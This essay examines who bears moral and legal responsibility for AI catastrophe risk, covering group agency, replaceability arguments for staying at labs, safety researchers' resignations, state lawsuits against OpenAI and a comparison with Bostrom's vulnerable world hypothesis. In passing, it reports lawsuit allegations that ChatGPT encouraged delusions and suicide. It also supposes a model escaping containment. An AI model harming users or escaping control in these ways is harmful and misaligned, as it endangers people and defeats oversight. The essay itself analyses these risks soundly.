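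Compensation is easier to divide than blame. If the 10,000 firms split the $10 billion equally, each would owe $1 million. But five people who rob a bank together aren't each a fifth as guilty as someone who robs it alone.

### When the group decides

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organization can be an agent in its own right, because its procedures can produce a judgment that most of its members don't share. Suppose a lab has a three-person committee and a rule to release a model if the testing is adequate and the containment is secure.

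| | Is the testing adequate? | Is the containment secure? | Would this member release the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee votes on the two conditions separately, both pass, and the lab releases a model that two of the committee's three members consider unsafe. Pettit holds that a group can be responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand what is at stake and controls what it does. A lab with a board, a safety team and test results meets all three requirements.

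Pettit also thinks a group can sometimes be responsible when none of its members is, which he calls the "problem of no hands". Braham and van Hees dispute this, and their doubts seem justified in the example, since B and C could have asked for a vote on the release itself. Holding the lab responsible therefore shouldn't excuse the people who run it.

List and Pettit's account covers each lab's skipped week and each firm's missing review. It doesn't cover the five labs as a group or the 10,000 firms as a group, because neither group has a shared way of making decisions. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* raises a similar difficulty about self-driving cars. Loose networks of companies develop them without a clear hierarchy, so it is hard to say in advance who is in command.

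### Can a crowd be responsible?

The philosopher Virginia Held argued that even strangers can share responsibility for failing to organize. If passengers on a train watch one man beat another, each might be too weak to stop him alone, but together they could do it easily. They are responsible for not acting together once the need is obvious.

The five labs resemble those passengers, except that they are also doing some of the beating. They know one another, employ people who understand the danger and could agree on a minimum period of testing. One obstacle is antitrust law. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, warns that companies would currently risk liability if they agreed to restrain themselves together (Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*). This risk is a reason for the labs to ask governments for an exemption,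 which each can do separately.

The 10,000 firms can't easily organize, and most don't know they have a reason to. Blaming all of them could also be unfair to those that took more care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* describes the long dispute over how to hold groups responsible for harm that only some members directly caused without being unjust to the rest.

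The political philosopher Iris Marion Young offered an answer that does not assign blame. Her example was sweatshops, where workers suffer even though shoppers, retailers and factory owners mostly follow accepted rules. In her "social connection model", everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust system shares a duty to change it, mainly by acting politically with others. How much each person should do depends on their power, privilege, interest in change and ability to act collectively.

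Young's model suits the 10,000 firms. A firm that couldn't have foreseen the damage can still report its errors, press its supplier for better warnings and support a rule that makes its competitors keep their reviews too. Her model also gives workers and customers affected by AI systems a role in the remedy, because they have the strongest interest in it.

Young's account suits the labs less well, since they have the power to change the system and a good idea of what they are risking. Martha Nussbaum objected that people who keep neglecting a duty eventually deserve blame. That seems right, and it applies to the firms too once they have had a few years of warnings.

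### The less careful rival

A common defense of working on dangerous AI is that someone less careful would otherwise do it. Benton describes safety researchers who feel that if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place, but if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm.

How much difference a person makes depends on whether someone else would do the work. Suppose a researcher's work on making models more capable adds 10 units of risk a year, and a careless replacement would add 15. If the lab is sure to fill the job, leaving raises the risk by 5 units a year. If there is a one in three chance that the job stays empty, the expected risk is 10 units whether the researcher stays or leaves. If the chance is higher than that, leaving lowers the expected risk.

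For a safety researcher, what matters is how much good the replacement would do. Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, argues that labs have plenty of talented applicants for alignment jobs, and that applicants who don't care about extinction would work on releasing the current model. A commenter replies that some of these jobs stay empty or go to weaker candidates, and that if replacements were as good, safety-minded people would be free to do something more useful elsewhere.

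For example, suppose a safety researcher removes 10 units of risk at a lab, and her replacement would remove 6. By staying, she therefore removes only 4 more units than her replacement would. If she could remove 7 units by working for an outside evaluator, she should leave, because she and her replacement would together remove 13 units, compared with 10 if she stayed.

The same defense could justify almost any job at a lab. Halberstadt admits he can't clearly explain why it wouldn't also support work on more powerful models, which he considers obviously bad.

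### Does being replaceable reduce blame?

A contract killer can't escape blame by saying the client would have hired someone else. Even if the victim would have died anyway, the killer still chose to cause the death. If that defense worked, a client with two willing killers could arrange a murder for which neither killer was to blame.

Bernard Williams described a harder case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons, can take a job developing them. If he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take it. If only consequences count, George should accept. Williams thought that people also have a special responsibility for what they themselves do, which this reasoning leaves out.

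The contract killer claims only that the same harm would have happened anyway, but George can claim that taking part reduces the harm. George's claim can justify an act, and so lessen or remove blame, if he has good evidence for it and no better option. It doesn't justify working as hard as the zealot would have.

A lab that skips a week of testing can rarely make George's claim. Its haste adds to the danger its rivals already pose, unless only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe.

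The programmer Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that every competitor can tell itself that powerful AI is dangerous, that "we are the good guys" and that it must therefore build it first. Several labs could fairly make this argument, since each only has to be more careful than the rival that would take its place. But if each of five labs believes it is the most careful, at least four are wrong. Outside evaluators are therefore better placed than a lab's own staff to judge how careful it is compared with its rivals.

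Among the 10,000 firms, even one that loses customers by keeping its reviewer at least stops contributing to the harm itself.

### Should safety-minded staff leave?

This argument became public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as writing that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped what was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff had, but "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves" (quoted by Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet).

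Coxon left two months before his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This makes it hard to dismiss his warning as self-interested, though it doesn't show that he is right about the risk.

Two senior colleagues publicly agreed with parts of what he said. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Staff who hold such views can't claim they were unaware of the risk if a catastrophe happens.

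The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* calls the situation a trap rather than hypocrisy, because nobody believes they can stop alone. "Trap" fairly describes a company's incentives, but it fits individual researchers less well, since they can usually find other well-paid work. By Thompson's standard, a choice is still voluntary if the consequences of refusing are bearable.

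On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked safety-minded staff at frontier AI companies to quit. In his letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he grants that insiders have information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thinks safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with their main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects each company's claim that only it would deploy AI morally, because he thinks none of them is ready to build AI safely.

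Bengio has a stake in his advice because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build safe AI, and he writes in his letter that it needs people. He also writes that he once ignored warnings about his own research because he wanted to keep doing it. His change of direction is an example of remedial responsibility. Leaving a field doesn't undo what someone has contributed, but a person who helped create a danger may have a stronger duty to reduce it.

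The fullest case for staying comes from a post by the essayist Scott Alexander against what he calls SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"). *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes his argument. Alexander would prefer a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen. He sees the next best hope as the companies most concerned about safety staying ahead and using their lead to make AI safe. If their most careful people quit, those companies lose both the lead and the ability to use it well.

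Alexander compares the labs to countries at war, and he wouldn't ask good people to desert Ukraine's army just because war is evil. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, responds with the analogy of a militia that plans to overthrow Mexico's government before the drug cartels can, then arrest the cartels and restore democracy. A government that stopped the cartels would be very unlikely to reward the militia.

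These comparisons differ mainly in whether the better side itself endangers bystanders. A Ukrainian victory wouldn't threaten to kill everyone, but a careful lab's AI might. Alexander's comparison is stronger if the careful lab can make its AI much safer than a rival's, and Pace's is stronger if nobody yet knows how to do that.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes an option between racing and giving up. A lab would stop capabilities work, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if its rivals didn't follow. A less careful rival would gain only a limited lead, so the replaceability defense would be much weaker. The lab might still struggle to decide when to resume, because the evidence about whether rivals were really pausing could be ambiguous.

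Staying at an AI lab is easiest to defend for people whose safety work would otherwise go to someone less concerned about catastrophe. Halberstadt advises them to announce their red lines before they start, so that friends can hold them to account. Staying is much harder to defend for people who mainly make models more powerful, unless their lab really is safer than its rivals and uses its lead for safety.

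### What can a lawsuit do?

Some American states are trying to hold one AI company, OpenAI, legally responsible for harm. Florida sued it in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on October 14, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The eight allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. It replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

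California's November 16 suit against OpenAI bears more directly on safety margins. The state claims that the July attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026).

A court can handle these claims because each concerns one company and a particular product or incident. If California wins, other labs will have a reason to improve their containment. But if a suit slowed only OpenAI, its rivals would gain customers, which may be one reason OpenAI prefers rules for everyone.

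In the case of the five labs, victims could sue the lab whose model failed, but they would probably recover little. OpenAI's reported valuation is about $1.4 trillion, while losing half of world GDP would cost more than $50 trillion a year, so selling the whole company would cover less than 3 per cent of one year's loss. The other four labs would normally owe nothing, because courts rarely award damages for a risk that injured nobody.

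The 10,000 firms would be even harder to sue. Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct, and each firm could show that it would have.

Judges have sometimes relaxed this requirement. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the daughters of women who had taken the drug DES during pregnancy couldn't tell which of many manufacturers had made the pills their mothers took. California's Supreme Court allowed them to recover damages from manufacturers in proportion to each one's market share. That worked because the pills were interchangeable and sales were measurable. Nobody records how much each firm's missing review contributed to a failure of oversight.

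Nuclear power offers a better model for the labs. If an accident at an American reactor causes more damage than its operator's insurance covers, every reactor operator has to pay into a common fund, up to a limit. A similar fund for frontier AI would give each lab a financial reason to care whether the other four had skipped a week of testing. For the 10,000 firms, regulators could specify which decisions need a human reviewer. They could enforce that rule without waiting for damage to occur or proving which firm caused it.

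## What does the vulnerable world hypothesis add to other accounts of the same problem?

Bostrom's hypothesis adds a threshold for how bad the outcome must be and a distinction between a few powerful actors and many weak ones. It is less useful for explaining why a particular lab or firm takes a risk, and its urn metaphor can be misleading.

The vulnerable world hypothesis and the two accounts closest to it appeared at about the same time. A draft of Bostrom's paper was circulating by November 2018, the other two accounts came out in February and July 2019, and a journal published his final version in November 2019.

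### Accidents, misuse and structure

People often divide AI risks into accidents, in which a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, in which somebody uses it unethically. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, object that this division focuses attention on the last step before the harm. They want analysts to also consider structure, meaning the incentives people face and the surroundings in which they make decisions.

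Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables meant that governments had to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. On one disputed interpretation, this helped cause the war and widen it, without the trains malfunctioning or anyone needing to misuse them.

A more recent example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, and that engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

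Better engineers might have helped, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe think the career and market pressures also had to change. They compare such cases to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the avalanche.

### A problem of cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, start from the reasons a company has to make safe products. Customers may refuse to buy dangerous ones, courts may award damages and regulators may impose fines. These reasons seem weaker for AI than for most products. Customers and regulators can't easily judge how safe a model is, and a company can't lose more than it owns, however large the catastrophe.

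Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, but they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that companies in established industries bear more of the cost of their safety failures.

When companies bear too little of that cost, competition can create a collective action problem, such as a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Such problems aren't always bad for the public. Customers benefit from a price war, for example.

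Whether a lab cooperates depends on what it expects its rival to do. Let p be the probability it gives to the rival being careful. The lab's payoff is a if both are careful, b if only the lab is, c if only the rival is, and d if neither is. Care is the better choice when

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

Cooperation therefore becomes more likely with more trust (higher p), a larger shared gain from care (higher a), a smaller loss from being careful alone (higher b), a smaller reward for exploiting a careful rival (lower c), or a worse result when everyone is hasty (lower d).

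Suppose a is 50, b is 0, c is 40 and d is 20. The lab should be careful only if it is more than 67 per cent confident that its rival will be. Raising either a or b by 10, or lowering either c or d by 10, reduces that threshold to 50 per cent.

### One shortened test

Suppose a lab has planned eight weeks of testing for a new model. It learns that a rival will probably release a similar model in four weeks, so it stops testing after four and releases its own. The tests it skipped would have found a dangerous fault.

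An analyst who takes the structural perspective would ask why arriving four weeks late seemed so damaging. Relevant evidence would include internal messages, investors' deadlines, the way the lab rewards its managers, and the conduct of other labs. If most other labs cut their tests under similar pressure, replacing one manager would probably have changed little.

Askell and colleagues would look mainly at what the lab believed about its rival. Suppose the lab was 80 per cent confident that its rival would test fully, and the news lowered that to 50 per cent. With the payoffs above, its best choice switches from care to haste, even though the payoffs are the same. But if the lab would have cut the tests even when certain that its rival would wait, lack of trust wasn't the main problem. It may also have overrated the value of being first. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that companies entering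 a market later often do better, because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes.

Someone applying Bostrom's framework would first ask how much harm such decisions could do. If the fault makes a coding assistant delete a few files, there is no civilizational vulnerability. If the fault could let the model escape and do enormous damage, they would then ask how many labs could cause a disaster of that size, and whether those labs would have waited if they could have relied on one another to wait too.

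| | Structural risk | Collective action | Vulnerable world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | What pushed the lab toward haste? | Why didn't the labs cooperate? | Could decisions like this devastate civilization? |
| Cause of the shortened test | Commercial and career pressure | Payoffs and distrust that made haste the better choice | A dangerous capability in a world that can't make both labs wait |
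| Evidence | Records of the decision, and what others did under the same pressure | Gains from haste, and each lab's beliefs about the other | Size of the possible harm, its likelihood, and the number of labs able to cause it |

These diagnoses can all be correct at once. The lab might have had impatient investors, little trust in its rival, and a model capable of ending civilization.

### What the other accounts leave out

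Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis adds a threshold for severity, which neither of the other accounts has. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples range from a single death to nuclear war. Askell and colleagues say that a responsibly developed system will generally have a very low risk of irreversible catastrophe, but their analysis applies equally to a brake fault that led Volkswagen to recall over 8,000 vehicles. The threshold is useful because the incentives to skip a test can be identical for a harmless product and a catastrophic one, so studying incentives alone won't distinguish them. But Bostrom's benchmarks don't cover some grave outcomes, such as people losing control of their institutions while staying rich.

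Bostrom also makes a stronger claim about what happens by default than either of the other two accounts. Askell and colleagues leave open whether an AI race will become a collective action problem and how bad it would be. Zwetsloot and Dafoe anticipate part of Bostrom's default condition when they point out that a country can regulate its own companies, while no authority stands above the countries themselves. Bostrom adds that devastation would be extremely likely if this didn't change.

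That is also the hardest part to check. Nielsen points out that the hypothesis isn't testable in the usual sense, because it covers all possible future technologies. Even inventing a cheap way to wipe out humanity wouldn't show that the disaster was nearly inevitable. He still thinks knowledge of the world can make the hypothesis more or less plausible. For example, before people understood the physics, few would have guessed that nuclear weapons were possible.

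The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, is more skeptical. He accepts that Bostrom doesn't claim the world is vulnerable. But many people in technology say that individuals and small groups are becoming able to do more damage, and Hanson has yet to see a data series that shows this. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who maintains that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 2,000 years ago, and the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage small actors can do. By one index of lethality per dollar, nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles are about equal.

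This objection concerns Type-1 vulnerabilities, where individuals gain the power to destroy cities. A Type-2b vulnerability doesn't require anyone to become more destructive. Cars could become cleaner every year and still do more total damage if people drove many more of them. But Hanson's demand for data is fair in Type-2b cases too. Climate scientists can provide records of emissions and temperature, but nobody has comparable records of the harm from delegating to AI.

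The vulnerable world hypothesis also usefully distinguishes between few and many actors. Askell and colleagues use a table with two players, refer to "several" companies, and mention industrial pollution as a problem of the same kind. Their five factors don't distinguish an industry of three firms from one of three thousand. The avalanche comparison blurs the difference further. Many hikers might set off an avalanche, but any one of them could bury a village, so each can do far more damage than a motorist can do to the climate.

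The economist Mancur Olson had already argued in 1965 that large groups find it harder than small ones to provide something that benefits all their members, partly because nobody notices one person's contribution. Olson was explaining why people fail to contribute. Bostrom's types of vulnerability depend on how much harm each actor can do as well as on how many actors there are. The amount of harm matters when a single lab's model might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

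Bostrom's prediction about the effect of one actor's caution adds the least. Zwetsloot and Dafoe start by assuming that in many situations, changing one agent's behavior would leave the risk basically unchanged, which is very close to Bostrom's view of Type-2b. He adds only that caution might help slightly more in Type-2a.

Askell and colleagues are more informative because they explain how caution can spread. If one company visibly trusts another more, the other has reason to trust it in return, and distrust spreads in the same way. A lab's caution can influence others only if they can observe it. Suppose the lab had kept its eight weeks of testing and let its rival see this. If the rival faced the same payoffs and its confidence in the lab rose from 60 to 70 per cent, it would have switched from rushing to being careful.

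### Do the types get in the way?

Bostrom's types encourage analysts to pick one for each case. A race among a few labs with millions of paying customers doesn't fit neatly into either Type-2a or Type-2b, and calling it a mixture leaves out how the parts affect each other.

The structural account avoids this difficulty. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* describes structure as a perspective that people can take on any risk, so the Uber crash can be partly an accident and partly the result of bad incentives. But a perspective doesn't sort risks into categories. The paper acknowledges that it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural if every risk can have structural causes.

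One reader objected to calling the Uber crash just an accident, because the engineers must have realized that switching off the brake would probably make the car less safe. The discussion also mentions a finer legal scale, which runs from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to pure accident. On that scale, a lab is reckless if it knows its shortened tests might miss something dangerous, and negligent if it doesn't know but should.

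The word "structural" can also sound like an excuse. Rohin Shah, commenting on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, notes that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organization was in the wrong. The managers who shortened the test could still be in the wrong, because pressure can explain their decision without justifying it.

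Bostrom's types don't determine who is to blame either, and he doesn't treat their borders as perfectly sharp. For example, he calls his story about a nuclear test igniting the atmosphere an ambiguous case of Type-0. The types do little harm if people use them to ask who could do damage and how much, but they do more if choosing a label becomes the main goal.

### The trouble with the urn

Delegation to AI might end civilization without the single terrible invention that the image of a black ball suggests. Each system could work well, and the danger could come from depending on all of them together.

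Manheim (2020) makes a general argument of this kind in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*. He proposes that if technological development continues indefinitely, civilization will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse approaches certainty. White and gray balls could be enough to cause this, without a black ball. He replaces the urn with a robot exploring a landscape for rewards. The robot might fall into a trap, as in Bostrom's scenarios, or dig so much that the ground collapses under it.

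If a system needs every part to work, its risk of failure grows with the number of parts, just as the risk from independent model releases grows with the number of releases. If each part has a 1 per cent chance of failing, a system with 20 parts has an 18 per cent chance of failing, and one with 100 parts has a 63 per cent chance.

Dependence can also be hard to see. Carmakers bought metallic paint from several suppliers, partly to protect themselves, but all the suppliers got their pigment from one factory. The 2011 tsunami in Japan shut that factory down.

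Manheim thinks firms will spend too little on resilience, because the most a firm can lose is its existence, while its failure can also damage everyone who depends on it. Moderate spending could make the eventual collapse worse, because if small failures become rarer, people have time to build more complicated systems before something goes wrong, and by then they may have scrapped the old equipment and forgotten how to use it.

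Manheim presents fragility as a fifth possibility beside Bostrom's four, but he also compares it to pollution. It seems to fit Type-2b well, because many firms save money by each making a shared system slightly more fragile. Bostrom's metaphor of drawing inventions from an urn doesn't cover this gradual process, but his definition can, because it refers to a "level of technology", which doesn't have to be a single invention.

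The fragile world hypothesis isn't well established either. It assumes that at least one critical system, such as farming or transport, keeps giving up resilience for efficiency, that resources never become abundant enough to make spare capacity cheap, and that some weaknesses remain hard to find. Manheim says that if any of these assumptions is wrong, so is the hypothesis. He also admits that computer networks are not fragile, because engineers designed them to survive failures, though mainly the kinds they expected.

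Bostrom knows that the urn is too simple. He proposes adding balls whose texture gives a clue to their color, elastic bands that make one ball pull out others, and a crowd of prospectors all reaching in at once. The elastic bands represent inventions that lead to others, and the crowd at least suggests competition.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković objects that Bostrom almost never departs from his urn metaphor and treats invention as essentially random. Engineers develop, test and improve technologies in steps that build on earlier ones, so they often have some idea of what is coming. The objection is strong in the case of the shortened test, because the lab developed its model deliberately and chose to stop looking for faults after four weeks.

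### Feedback and institutions

Bostrom's definition of Type-2b only requires that many actors have an incentive to do a little damage. It doesn't describe how one actor's choice changes another's incentive, which is central to a race in which each lab cuts back on testing because another lab has. Bostrom does mention feedback, though. His worse version of global warming could include processes that amplify the warming, and his runaway mob grows stronger with every recruit.

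Zwetsloot and Dafoe consider both how competition affects the way people build AI and how AI can change the competition. For instance, AI might help a state track its enemy's missile submarines, which would make both sides more tempted to strike first in a crisis. Bostrom uses trackable submarines to illustrate Type-2a, but he mostly treats the world order as fixed in his definitions.

Nielsen argues that a technology can be more or less destructive depending on what surrounds it. Fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire-resistant materials, fire engines and building laws, and whether a molecule can cause a pandemic depends on the immune systems it encounters. He therefore thinks the hypothesis is about whole combinations of technologies and the ways people govern them. Similarly, an AI model that is good at hacking would do less harm in a world with secure software.

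Bostrom's framework can accommodate this, because he counts institutional designs as technologies and allows a vulnerability to close when people find a good enough defense. But he says little about how courts, insurers, customers or professional bodies might keep a danger from growing. Askell and colleagues pay more attention to such institutions, so they can offer an explanation for the drug industry's better record.

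Hanson also objects that Bostrom looks for new advantages of stronger governance without looking equally hard for new disadvantages, and he worries that reasoning from extreme and unlikely scenarios leads to bad policy. Bostrom does list several dangers of surveillance and world government. For example, despots could use surveillance to protect themselves from rebellion, and a harmful ideology could capture a world government. But he doesn't examine these dangers in depth, partly because he considers them well known, and he doesn't say whether the benefits outweigh them overall. Hanson replies that there are also dangers people don't yet appreciate. If he is right, that is a reason to doubt stronger governance as a remedy, but the world could still be vulnerable even if no one has a safe way to protect it.
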